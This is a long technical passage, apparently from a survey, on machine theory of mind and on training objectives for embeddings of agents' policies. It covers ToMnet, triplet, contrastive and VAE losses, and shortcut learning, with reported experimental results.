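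The pattern was clearer when Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on agents with windows of different sizes, so that it had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see. An agent's next move was an imperfect measure of what it had noticed, because agents with larger windows often responded late. In one example, the preferred object appeared right above an agent with a 5 × 5 window. The agent became only slightly more likely to move up on its next step, but after that it almost always went back for the object. Agents with a 3 × 3 window reacted faster, perhaps because a single step could take the object out of their sight.

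The result that most surprised the researchers came from a ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training. Its curves were qualitatively the same, so it can't have memorised how agents respond to swaps. It could still have learned that distant objects rarely affect an agent's next move, because agents in ordinary mazes often ignore objects outside their field of view.

### Predicting the beliefs that agents report

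Predictions of behaviour give little evidence about a belief that the agent isn't about to act on. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore added an output head, a small extra network, to the agents' memory. At every step, the head gave the probability that an object was in each of the maze's 121 squares, and the probability that it had gone. The agents learned to report these probabilities by comparing them with the objects' true locations. The policy doesn't use the reports, although both depend on the same memory.

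The ToMnet then learned to predict the reports along with the agent's behaviour, which added a term to its loss:

L_belief = −Σ_k Σ_s b_k(s) log b̂_k(s)

b_k(s) is the agent's reported probability that object k is at location s, and b̂_k(s) is the ToMnet's prediction of it. After training, the ToMnet made these predictions from the agent's movements alone. It correctly predicted that agents with small windows would report false beliefs more often, though its boundary between visible and hidden swaps was again too gradual. With an information bottleneck, e_char separated agents by window size and preferred object. It clearly distinguished blind agents from those with a 3 × 3 window, but hardly distinguished agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows, whose past behaviour gave little evidence of the difference.

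Rabinowitz and colleagues give two reasons why this method will probably not scale in its current form. First, it needs other agents' beliefs as training labels, and outside a simulator an observer rarely has such complete access to them. Second, nobody can train a network to predict beliefs about every aspect of the world. People can work out what someone believes about almost anything when they need to, whereas this ToMnet covers only the locations of five objects. The researchers suggest that a future system might form an abstract embedding of an agent's beliefs and answer questions about it.

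An observer could get training labels from its own mental states. *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation* (2022) takes this approach, training a model on the observing agent's own decisions and belief estimates. The model generalised to different agents, and learning beliefs and intentions together was especially useful when there were few examples. But these labels are a good guide only to agents that form beliefs in roughly the same way as the observer.

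### Reading behaviour or reading minds

The main objection to the gridworld test is that an observer could pass it without representing beliefs:

1. An agent with a 5 × 5 window sees a change exactly when it happens within two squares.
2. Whether an agent saw a swap therefore depends entirely on its distance from the objects that moved.
3. An observer that learns only to predict behaviour can use this distance directly, without representing what the agent sees or believes.
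4. Suppose the observer has learned that agents react to what is near them and return to the last place where their preferred object was near. It will predict that they ignore distant swaps and go back to the old square.
5. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the observer represents a false belief.

The second half of the rule in step 4 is necessary because nearness alone doesn't explain why an agent would return to a particular square. The ToMnet could learn such a rule, since its mental state net receives the earlier part of the episode. The agents with different windows weaken the objection, because no single distance works for all of them. But an observer could still estimate from past episodes the distance within which each agent reacts, without representing it as how far the agent can see. Predicting the reports doesn't settle the matter either, since the ToMnet received the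 correct reports as training labels.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about chimpanzees. In 2000, Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food, some of it hidden from the dominant by a barrier. The subordinate preferred the hidden food, and the researchers concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli objected that the subordinate might only be tracking the line from the dominant's eyes to the food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that this takes sophisticated cognition but say that it relies on "behavioral, rather than mental, intervening variables". The encyclopedia also cites the ToMnet as a possible reason to doubt that only a creature with a concept of belief could pass such tests.

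Simple networks can also learn the food contest. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a version in which the subordinate should take food that the dominant can't see and avoid food that the dominant can see. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) reports that the trained subordinate mostly did so, with occasional lapses. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) builds a larger set of tasks from the same contest. A small network with no special mechanism for theory of mind reached high accuracy when trained on the full variety of tasks, but had trouble generalising. This fits the idea that a network can learn rules for familiar situations without learning anything that works more generally.

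One reply is that attributing beliefs may require only a useful enough rule. Rabinowitz and colleagues cite Dennett for the view that people's models of one another should be judged by how well they support prediction and planning, and needn't match the mechanisms in other people's heads. Suppose the observer has a variable that records where the agent last saw the object. The variable keeps its value when the object moves out of the agent's sight and changes when the agent looks again. Combined with the agent's preference, it predicts the agent's next move. On Dennett's view, such a variable does what a belief does in everyday explanations of behaviour, and there may be nothing more for the observer to represent.

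A sceptic could still describe the variable as the last place where the object was near the agent. The answer then depends on how widely the observer uses it. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner consider Andrew Whiten's "intervening variable" criterion the closest thing to a proposal both sides could accept. The idea is that one variable can connect many kinds of evidence to many kinds of behaviour. If an agent can learn an object's location in four ways and respond in five, separate rules need 20 connections, while a shared variable needs nine. A shared variable should also work for combinations the observer has never encountered.

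### Testing for a belief variable

One way to test this is to separate what an agent can see from how far away it is. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed such an experiment in 1998. Chimpanzees would wear goggles and learn that those with one colour of frame are transparent and those with another are opaque. They would then have to predict how someone else wearing a pair would behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments with similar logic that have given positive results for chimpanzees, using coloured boxes, and for ravens, using peepholes. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result for dogs. Some sceptics remain unconvinced by the positive results.

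One test could use a gridworld with opaque and transparent walls in different colours. The observer would first learn how the walls affect whether agents approach food they have never seen. The researchers would then swap a familiar object behind an opaque wall, two squares from the agent. An observer that relies on nearness would predict that the agent reacts to the swap, while one that tracks what the agent has seen would predict that it returns to the object's old place. Even an observer that passed might only have learned to ignore everything behind opaque walls.

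A stronger test would be to look in e_mental for a record of where the agent last saw the object, then change that record while keeping the maze and the agent's past behaviour the same. If the record works like a belief, the predicted next move, route and report should all shift towards the new location. If the network uses separate rules, only some of these predictions might change. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

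Doering and colleagues ran a similar test on their own model by editing its explicit belief estimates. Every destination in their simulator is open, so any belief that one is closed is false. For agents halfway along their route, the researchers changed the estimate for the true destination to closed. The predicted probability of going there fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. When they averaged the results for each agent, the effect was clear for new agents but only borderline for familiar ones.

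The belief estimates were poor. They were right for 76 per cent of entries, but a model that labelled every destination open would be right at least 79 per cent of the time, because each agent believed that at most five of the 24 destinations were closed. The model did find some of the false beliefs, which labelling every destination open would always miss. Its F1 score for false beliefs, which combines how many it found with how many of its guesses were right, was 33 per cent. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of destination predictions by less than one percentage point.

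Doering and colleagues also gave simulated agents the edited beliefs and let them choose a destination. The model's top prediction matched the agent's choice less than 10 per cent of the time, but its top five predictions included the choice about a third of the time, which was better than chance. The model's explicit belief variable therefore affects predictions in the expected direction, but weakly. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of false beliefs in the training data.

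### Limited hearing and beliefs about beliefs

The ToMnet had an easier task than most observers because it could see everything that happened. *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) puts agents in a game where each must model the others while acting on incomplete information. Three or four agents move around a grid, exchanging pieces of information. They see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours, so an agent may see two others meet without knowing what they said. An agent that has collected every piece can go to its own base for a large reward. It then forgets what it learned from others and starts collecting again.

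The researchers gave some agents a table K, in which K_ij records whether the agent thinks that agent j knows piece i. The table is updated at every turn:

K_ij(t) = (F_ij or S_ij or K_ij(t−1)) and not (B_j and E_j)

Here F_ij means that agent j had the piece at the start, which everyone knows, and S_ij means that j heard the piece this turn. B_j means that j is on its base, and E_j means that j has all the pieces and will therefore forget. An agent can work out S_ij for conversations it hears, but has to guess for the others. A conservative version assumes that nothing was said out of the agent's hearing. A greedy version assumes that each speaker chose the piece that the fewest of its listeners knew.

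Sclar and colleagues compared these agents with others that had no memory, a general-purpose recurrent memory or access to everyone's true knowledge. The table shows the average reward per agent in three of the 12 settings:

| Agent | 4 agents, 6 × 6 grid, 4 pieces | 4 agents, 12 × 12 grid, 4 pieces | 3 agents, 12 × 12 grid, 6 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34 | 17 | 33 |
| Recurrent memory | 30 | 32 | 24 |
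| Conservative table | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Greedy table | 34 | 34 | 61 |
| True knowledge supplied | 70 | 55 | 40 |

Across all the settings, agents given others' true knowledge earned 127 per cent more reward on average than agents without memory. Sclar and colleagues conclude that modelling what others know is valuable and still difficult. But reward measures this modelling only indirectly. In the last column, agents that estimated others' knowledge did better than agents that received it, although results varied widely between runs. A simple hand-written strategy also beat the agents given true knowledge whenever there were more pieces than agents, so some of the difficulty lay in learning to play well.

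These tables cover what other agents know, but not what they think about one another's knowledge. *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (2021) adds this second level. Each agent has a private state that the others can't observe. An agent estimates another agent's private state from its actions, much as type-based reasoning does, and also estimates what that other agent believes about the first agent's private state. It uses both estimates to choose an action. This requires a model of the other agent's policy, which the agents learn during joint training.

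It is harder to show that an agent uses beliefs about beliefs than to build them into it. Sclar and colleagues designed a test in which a red agent should meet a blue agent, which is on its way to a third agent in the bottom-left corner. The third agent has nothing to offer red, so red should head for that corner only if it can anticipate where blue will go. Agents with access to everyone's true knowledge passed 76 per cent of the time, but agents with no memory passed 74 per cent. Sclar and colleagues suspect that red could pass by responding directly to blue's movement.

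## Training objectives and the embeddings they produce

ToMnet's embeddings separated agents by favourite object and window size because both helped to predict what the agents would do. A different loss could have produced quite different embeddings from the same recordings. For example, if every cook in a kitchen ties the apron differently, an encoder trained to recognise the cooks could succeed by recording only the knot, whereas one trained to predict their next moves would have to record how they cook. Most encoders are trained with imitation, identification, contrastive learning or variational autoencoding, and many combine two of these.

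### Imitation

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, compared imitation with identification, and later researchers still use their method as a baseline. Their encoder passes each observation and action through a small network and averages the results over the episode. To train it by imitation, they draw two different episodes, e₁ and e₂, by the same agent. The encoder turns e₂ into a vector f(e₂), and the decoder uses that vector to predict the agent's actions in e₁:

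L_imitation = −Σ_(o,a)∈e₁ log π̂(a | o, f(e₂))

All agents share one decoder, which uses the vector to predict a particular agent's behavior. A separate network for each agent would need many episodes of that agent and couldn't handle new ones, while a single network without the vector could only predict what the average agent does. The encoder and decoder use different episodes, so the vector helps only if it stores features that carry over from one episode to the next. If they used the same episode, the vector could also help by storing chance events, such as a fall at step 40.

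Imitation lets the encoder discard any difference between agents that doesn't affect their actions, and it gives little weight to differences that rarely affect them. Suppose two equally common wrestlers behave identically for 499 steps of a bout, but at the remaining step one always dodges left and the other right. A decoder that can't tell them apart has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, at that step. Telling them apart lowers the average loss per step by only 0.0014, even if the dodge decides the bout.

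Imitation can still capture identity in great detail when data are plentiful. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the moves of 47,864 chess players. The players share the network and a set of small add-on modules, and each player has a style vector of 256 numbers that determines how the modules are mixed. To identify who played a set of 100 games, the researchers fit a new style vector to those games and find the most similar stored vector. This picks the right player 94.4 per cent of the time, although the network was not trained to tell players apart. Because the method has no encoder, it needs further training to obtain each vector, which is slower than amortised inference.

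### Identification

The identification objective trains the encoder to place episodes by the same agent close together and episodes by different agents far apart. Grover and colleagues use a triplet loss, which compares the embeddings of three episodes: a reference episode r, another episode p by the same agent, and an episode n by a different agent.

d = (1 + exp(|r − n| − |r − p|))⁻²

Here |r − n| is the distance from the reference to an episode by a different agent, and |r − p| is the distance to the other episode by the same agent. The loss is about 0.07 when |r − n| = 2 and |r − p| = 1, 0.25 when the distances are equal, and about 0.53 when |r − n| = 1 and |r − p| = 2. It depends only on the difference between the distances. Once |r − n| exceeds |r − p| by 5, the loss is about 0.00004, so training does little to separate the agents further.

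The triplet loss rewards any feature that stays the same across an agent's episodes and differs between agents. Once the encoder can tell the agents apart, it can discard everything else, including most information about how each agent acts. The loss also pushes apart two agents with nearly the same policy just as it does two agents with opposite policies, so distances between embeddings need not reflect how similarly the agents behave.

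The hybrid loss adds the two together:

L_hybrid = L_imitation + λd

Grover and colleagues chose the weight λ from four values between 0.01 and 0.5, using interactions held out from training. They describe their framework as unsupervised, but both losses require knowing which agent produced each episode. *On Learning Informative Trajectory Embeddings for Imitation, Classification and Regression* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this requirement as a reason for developing a method that needs no such labels.

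### Comparing the losses on wrestlers and speakers

Grover and colleagues tested the three losses in a competitive environment and a cooperative one. In RoboSumo, the competitive environment, two simulated four-legged robots wrestle. Each robot observes 120 numbers describing its own body and its opponent's position, and sets eight joint torques at every step. A bout that lasts 500 steps is a draw. The researchers trained 25 wrestlers by reinforcement learning and recorded ten bouts between every pair.

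In ParticleWorld, a speaker sees the colour of a target landmark and sends a binary message to a listener, which has to move to that landmark from among three. The two share a reward that is higher the closer the listener ends up to the target. To make the 28 speakers different, the researchers blocked one or two of the seven bits in each speaker's messages, which can be done in 28 ways. They trained 28 listeners, each with two of the speakers, and recorded 1,000 episodes for each pairing. The encoder's task was to represent the listeners.

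The researchers defined new cases using an agent-interaction graph, in which each point is an agent and each line joins two agents that have interacted. Weak generalisation means handling new pairings of agents from the training set, which adds only lines to the graph. Strong generalisation means handling new agents, which adds points as well. For the weak test in RoboSumo, they trained on about 60 per cent of the pairings. For the strong test, they trained on 15 wrestlers and kept five for validation and five for testing. In ParticleWorld, the strong test used 14 listeners for training and seven each for validation and testing.

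They measured how tightly the embeddings clustered with the intra-inter cluster ratio:

IICR = average distance between embeddings of the same agent / average distance between embeddings of different agents

A lower ratio is better. The formula includes each embedding's zero distance from itself, so an encoder that had learned nothing would score slightly below 1, at about 0.9 with ten episodes per agent and 0.99 with a hundred.

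| Loss | RoboSumo, weak | RoboSumo, strong | ParticleWorld, weak | ParticleWorld, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| Identification | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Hybrid | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Identification gave the tightest clusters in ParticleWorld, as one would expect from a loss that rewards tight clustering. In RoboSumo, however, imitation alone did better than identification, and the hybrid did best. A likely explanation is that a wrestler's way of moving affects nearly all its actions, so an encoder trained by imitation has to represent it consistently from bout to bout. That representation would then distinguish the wrestlers even without a loss that rewards separating them, and it may transfer to new wrestlers better than cues learned only to tell the training wrestlers apart.

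In ParticleWorld, the researchers conditioned a policy network for the speakers on the listener's embedding. Many of the differences between listeners would not help predict a speaker's messages, so imitation could discard them, while identification rewarded any stable difference. The comparison therefore suggests that imitation produces well-separated embeddings when the differences between agents often show up in the actions it has to predict. However, these ratios differ by at most 0.08 between losses, and the researchers report them without error bars.

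The difference between known and new agents is clearer. New wrestlers clustered about as well as familiar ones, but for new listeners the ratio rose from 0.50–0.58 to 0.82–0.86. At a ratio of 0.85, episodes by the same listener are on average only 15 per cent closer together than episodes by different listeners. Each wrestler had faced many opponents, whereas each listener had worked with only two speakers, which probably made it harder to separate the listener's habits from its partners'.

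Grover and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from two wrestlers' embeddings whether a bout would end in a win, a loss or a draw. For new pairings, accuracy was 73 per cent with the hybrid embeddings, 71 with imitation and 67 with identification. For new wrestlers, it was 60 per cent with imitation and 56 with the other two. Identification did worse than imitation in both tests, so telling wrestlers apart evidently isn't the same as measuring how well they fight.

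The researchers then trained new wrestlers against five of the existing ones, giving some of the new wrestlers the opponent's embedding as an extra input. All the new wrestlers won almost every bout against the opponents they had trained with. Against five other existing wrestlers, those with embeddings did better than those without, and those with hybrid embeddings did best. Replacing the embedding with zeros or with a different opponent's embedding reduced the win rate, so the wrestlers were using the information. In direct bouts, the wrestler with hybrid embeddings beat the one without any 67 per cent of the time.

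The speakers showed a similar benefit. None of the methods could train a useful speaker for all 28 listeners at once, so Grover and colleagues kept the 14 listeners that had earned the most reward and used six for training, four for validation and four for testing:

| Speaker's additional input | Reward with training listeners | Reward with test listeners |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.66 | −18.99 |
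| Imitation embedding | −11.68 | −17.75 |
| Identification embedding | −11.68 | −17.68 |
| Hybrid embedding | −11.77 | −17.20 |

The hybrid embedding raised the speaker's reward with new listeners by 1.79. This is about a quarter of the 7.33 that the speaker without embeddings lost when it moved from familiar listeners to new ones, though the test used only four listeners. The speaker also earned more with the hybrid embedding than with the identification embedding, although identification had produced tighter clusters in ParticleWorld.

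### Contrasting many agents at once

A triplet contains only one stranger. Contrastive learning generalises the idea by comparing each episode with a whole batch of others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, draw two trajectories from each of N policies and use the NT-Xent loss, short for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. For an embedding z_i and its partner z_j, which comes from the same policy, the loss is

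ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/t) / Σ_k≠i exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/t)]

The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and t is a temperature. Minimizing the loss amounts to learning to pick, from the other 2N − 1 embeddings, the one that belongs to the same policy as z_i.

Lowering the temperature t in a contrastive loss gives more weight to the negatives most similar to the embedding being compared. Suppose there are three policies with two embeddings each, so each embedding has one positive from the same policy and four negatives from the others. If the positive's similarity is 0.9 and each negative's is 0.1, the loss is 0.59 at t = 0.5 and 0.001 at t = 0.1. If one negative's similarity rises to 0.8, the losses become 0.89 and 0.31. At the lower temperature, almost the entire loss now comes from that one negative, so training concentrates on separating the agents that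 are easiest to confuse.

The number of agents limits how much the loss can make the encoder keep. *TACO*, a 2023 paper on reinforcement learning from images, gives the bound for the closely related InfoNCE loss:

I(X, Y) ≥ ln N − L

Here N is the number of candidates, L is the loss, and I(X, Y) is the mutual information between the two members of a matching pair. If two episodes have nothing in common except the agent, their mutual information is at most the information needed to identify that agent. For five equally common agents, this maximum is ln 5, or 1.61 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Once the encoder can distinguish the five agents, the contrastive loss does not reward it for encoding anything else about their behaviour.

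Studies of chess players use a similar loss. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) describes a batch with 20 games by each of 40 players. Training moves each game's embedding towards the average embedding of its player's other games and away from the averages of the other 39 players. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) adds terms that tighten each player's cluster and push the players' averages in broadly opposite directions. This makes grandmasters easier to tell apart, but it may hide which of them play alike.

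The way researchers choose matching pairs affects what a contrastive encoder discards. Wang and colleagues pair two trajectories of the same policy from games against different opponents, which encourages the encoder to ignore the opponent. In poker, their encoder was better than Grover and colleagues' hybrid at identifying policies but slightly worse at predicting payoffs.

In *Contrastive Learning-Based Agent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Chang and colleagues (2024) train an encoder to match two windows cut from the same episode and to separate them from every other episode in the batch. This requires no labels, but the loss also separates episodes that share a policy. With ten equally common policies, about one in ten of the other episodes follows the same policy. The encoder can also match the windows by features of that episode, such as where the obstacles were. The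 embeddings still clustered by policy in a predator-prey game, with a cluster ratio that fell from 0.89 after ten steps to 0.74 after 40. The embeddings of two policies overlapped, and Ma and colleagues found that these policies behaved similarly.

In *X-Ego* (2025), the matching pairs are video clips from different teammates at the same moment. Details specific to one player make the clips harder to match, so the encoder learns the situation the team shares. Depending on the pairs, the same loss formula can therefore produce an embedding of the individual or one that leaves the individual out. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that badly chosen pairs can add information unrelated to style or collapse different styles together.

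### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, assumes that a hidden vector z determines an agent's policy and that z follows a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. Calculating the probability of a trajectory τ would mean averaging over every possible z, which is intractable. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can't exceed the log-probability, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

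log p(τ) ≥ E_q[log p(τ | z)] − KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | τ) is the distribution the encoder outputs. The gap between the two sides is the divergence of q from the true posterior p(z | τ), so an encoder that reduces this gap to zero performs exact Bayesian inference under the model's assumptions.

Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that for agents the first term reduces to imitation. An agent's observations depend on the environment and on everyone's actions, so z only has to help predict the agent's action from its observation. Unlike Grover and colleagues, they predict actions in the same trajectory that the encoder received, which would ordinarily allow z to store incidental details of that episode.

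The KL term limits this. It is the same penalty as in the ToMnet's information bottleneck, again often multiplied by a weight β. Averaged over trajectories, it is at least as large as the mutual information between z and τ. The vector needs ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information to distinguish the two wrestlers who differ in a single dodge. This improves the predictions for the bout by at most 0.69 nats, so recording the difference gains nothing at β = 1. If the wrestlers differed at 20 steps, the same information would improve the predictions by 13.9 nats. A VAE therefore favours persistent habits and removes rare ones, even when the rare ones matter most to an opponent.

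The penalty can also remove all information from the embedding. In this failure, called posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the same distribution for every input and the decoder learns to ignore it. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023) gives an example from CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, in which a VAE with discrete codes mapped every state to the same code. That VAE encoded states of the environment, but models of agents are at similar risk because the decoder also receives the agent's observation and may predict most actions well enough from that alone. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) lists remedies including reducing the weight of the KL term and raising it gradually during training, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did.

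Papoudakis and Albrecht compared a VAE with Grover and colleagues' hybrid by estimating how much information each method's embeddings contained about which of five opponents they represented. With five opponents, the maximum is 1.61 nats. The hybrid's embeddings contained between 1.16 and 1.41 nats and the VAE's between 0.81 and 0.87, a difference Papoudakis and Albrecht attribute mainly to the triplet loss. But more information about identity did not consistently lead to higher reward. Adding the triplet loss to the VAE helped noticeably in two communication tasks, where the controlled agent has to know which code its partner uses.

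A VAE needs no agent labels, so it is useful for recordings of unknown origin. Ge and colleagues divide each trajectory into skills, or short stretches of purposeful behaviour, then train a VAE on the sequence of skills. Averaging the skills lost too much information, partly because it ignores their order. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) also starts from unlabelled episodes. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses a VAE for partners who are often out of sight.

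*Dreaming Of Others* (2026) changes what the penalty applies to. Its loss adds the following term to the usual action prediction:

α × KL(q(z_t | h_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t−1, a_t−1))

Here h_t summarises the history up to step t. The training objective compares the encoder's output with the model's prediction from one step earlier, whereas an ordinary VAE compares it with a fixed normal distribution. Once the embedding captures a teammate's habit, retaining that information therefore adds little to the penalty, while sudden changes in the embedding increase it. This suits a teammate with a stable policy, but it could slow the response to one who switches policies.

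*MA-JEPA* (2026) predicts the embedding of an agent's observation instead of reconstructing the observation, so the encoder can discard unpredictable visual or numerical detail. This creates another way for the embeddings to collapse, since a constant embedding is perfectly predictable. *MA-JEPA* adds a regulariser to prevent this.

### Choosing which differences matter

None of these losses specifies which differences between agents a controlled agent should respond to. One option is implicit modelling, in which the agent keeps information about a partner only if that helps it earn reward. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies such agents.

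*PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show which distinctions between teammates an agent's embedding must preserve. The agent has two teammates, each of type A, B or C, and must choose 0 or 1. The correct choice is 0 if the teammates are A and C, and 1 otherwise. If the two teammates always have different types and the three possible pairs are equally common, an agent whose embedding records only that the types differ can succeed at most two thirds of the time. The same limit applies to any embedding that merges the pair A and B with the pair A and C. Merging A and B with B and C does not lower the success rate, because both pairs require the same action.

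Their method applies this idea with a contrastive loss that treats two teammates as a matching pair if they share a "phenotype", meaning that the researchers trained them with the same reward adjustments. One phenotype might be aggressive and another cautious. The encoder can then discard information about a teammate's identity and keep information about its coordination style. When an encoder was trained only to reconstruct teammates' observations and actions, the embeddings of two phenotypes largely overlapped. The contrastive loss separated them more clearly.

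On a combat task in the video game StarCraft with previously unseen phenotypes, the full method won 10.8 per cent of games and the best alternative won 8.3 per cent. Each figure has a margin of nearly six percentage points, so this comparison alone doesn't establish an advantage. Across five tasks, the average relative gain was 21 per cent. The labels are available because the researchers set the rewards themselves, which they couldn't do for human teammates.

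Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, arrange embeddings by results. They combine a VAE with a ranking loss, which for policies i and j is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(−|z_i − z_j|) / Σ_l exp(−|z_i − z_l|)]

The sum covers every policy l whose return (total reward) differs from policy i's by at least as much as policy j's does. Suppose i earns 6,000 and two other policies earn 5,900 and 2,000. When j is the policy that earns 5,900, the sum includes both of them, so training moves j closer to i than the policy that earns 2,000 is. Unlike a triplet loss, the ranking loss specifies how far apart different agents should be relative to one another.

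Li and colleagues tested the embedding space on a simulated running robot. In 100 versions of the task, they searched the space for a policy that would reach a target speed reward without using too much energy. According to the model's own predictions of reward, the search succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the full method, compared with 11 per cent with a plain VAE, 55 per cent with a VAE and an ordinary contrastive loss, and 62 per cent with the ranking loss but no variational penalty. When they ran the policies found with the full method, the speed reward missed its target by about 12 per cent on average.

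However, policies with similar returns can behave very differently. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, built a treasure hunt in which policies with almost the same returns steer a submarine in opposite directions. A ranking loss would pull these policies' embeddings together, leaving only the VAE's reconstruction term to keep them apart. Mone and colleagues instead train their encoder on trajectories without using returns. The encoder processes each trajectory twice with different dropout masks, and a contrastive loss trains it to match the two resulting embeddings. They then look for policies with similar returns but very different behaviour, so that a person can inspect them before choosing one.

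## Whether an embedding holds the policy or a shortcut

None of these training objectives guarantees that an embedding will capture the policy itself, the mapping from situations to actions. An encoder can often tell agents apart by where they go or which actions they favour. Suppose two cooks each prepare 50 fish and 50 steaks in an evening:

| | Fish | Steak | Dishes grilled | Dishes fried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
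| Cook A | Always grills | Always fries | 50 | 50 |
| Cook B | Always fries | Always grills | 50 | 50 |

The cooks receive the same orders and grill equally often, but they cook every dish differently from each other. An observer that records only how often each cook takes each action can't tell them apart and predicts no better than chance, while one that has learned each cook's mapping from orders to actions predicts correctly for every dish.

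Suppose that 80 of the 100 orders are for fish. Cook A grills 80 dishes and cook B grills 20, so an encoder can identify them by how often they grill. On an evening with 20 fish and 80 steaks, cook A grills 20 dishes and cook B grills 80. Neither policy has changed, but an encoder that relies on this frequency now labels each cook as the other.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data differ systematically. In their toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons by where the shape appeared. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance. They argue that discriminative training is prone to shortcuts because any feature that separates the categories is enough. The identification losses in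 the previous section are discriminative. Testing on new episodes from the same source can't reveal a shortcut, because those episodes contain the same cue.

The difference between frequencies and policies matters in detecting chess cheats. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated honest players, whose moves get worse in difficult positions, and cheats who consult a chess engine in those positions. The two can have the same average accuracy and choose the engine's top move equally often. Turk and Polson therefore treat a game as a path through two quantities, difficulty and move quality, and calculate the signed area the path sweeps out. The area averages about zero for honest players and is positive when good moves follow jumps in difficulty. Their test caught blatant cheats with probability 0.98 but hardly ever caught subtle ones. All the players were synthetic,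 so it is unknown how well the test would work on real cheats.

### Fitting a vector to each episode

In *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior*, Andrew Kang and Priya Narasimhan try to recover policies from unlabelled episodes. Their method, Behavioral INR, represents a policy as a function from states to actions, an idea borrowed from image models that represent a picture as a function from pixel coordinates to colours. All policies share one network, f, and a vector z of 64 numbers adjusts the signals inside it to make it behave like a particular policy.

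During training, every episode has its own z, which training adjusts together with the shared weights. For a new episode, the weights stay fixed and an optimiser changes only z, in 40 steps, to minimise

Σ_t error(a_t, f(s_t, z)) + 0.0001 × |z|²

Here f(s_t, z) is the predicted action in state s_t, a_t is the action the agent took, and the last term keeps z small. The result is the setting of the shared network that best reproduces the episode's actions from its states.

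An ordinary encoder learns during training which features of a history to turn into z, and those features may stop identifying the policy when the situations change. Fitting skips that learned step, so on the evening with few fish it could still find the setting that grills fish and fries steak. But if an episode contains only fish, fitting cannot distinguish settings that differ only in how they treat steak. Like Omi and colleagues' style vectors, it gives up the speed of amortised inference, and it assumes that the agent keeps to one policy throughout the episode.

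### Changing the situations but not the policy

To test for shortcuts, Kang and Narasimhan divide each policy's data into two regions and vary which regions they use for training and testing. In a split they call specialization, they train on the first region and test the same policies on the second. In generalization, they train on the second and test on the first. In conflation, one policy appears only in the first region and another only in the second, in both training and testing, so an encoder can succeed by recognising the region rather than the policy.

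The shift can affect the states, as in the evening with fewer fish, or how often each action is taken overall. For a simulated four-legged robot, the researchers selected moments in which different policies took similar actions, which makes action frequencies less informative. After training the encoder without policy labels, they fit a linear probe to the frozen vectors to test whether the policy can be identified from them.

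The synthetic policies were random smooth functions from states to actions. After a shift, Behavioral INR and a variational autoencoder with discrete codes both reached a probe accuracy of 61 per cent, while the other methods reached 49 to 57 per cent. When the researchers identified each vector by its nearest neighbour, the discrete codes scored 59 per cent and Behavioral INR 48 per cent. Results also varied a lot between runs, so this experiment gives little support for Behavioral INR.

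The results were clearer for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On public recordings, all four main methods identified the policies perfectly, but controllers with different amounts of training often put the robot in different states, so the probe may have needed only those states. Kang and Narasimhan then built a version 20 times larger, with longer episodes and a harder split:

| Method | Probe accuracy | Median squared error of predicted actions |
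|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.313 |
| Transformer encoder with a similar decoder | 0.62 | 0.387 |
| Diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Behavioral INR | 1.00 | 0.398 |

The variational autoencoder predicted actions best, but its vectors did not reliably separate the policies. Behavioral INR separated them perfectly despite a larger prediction error. Kang and Narasimhan explain that a model with access to recent history can predict well from local correlations. For example, a robot's movements are often smooth, so the last few actions may nearly determine the next one. An encoder can lower its error by storing those actions in z, even if it is hard to tell from them which policy produced them. A low action-prediction error is therefore poor evidence that an embedding represents the policy.

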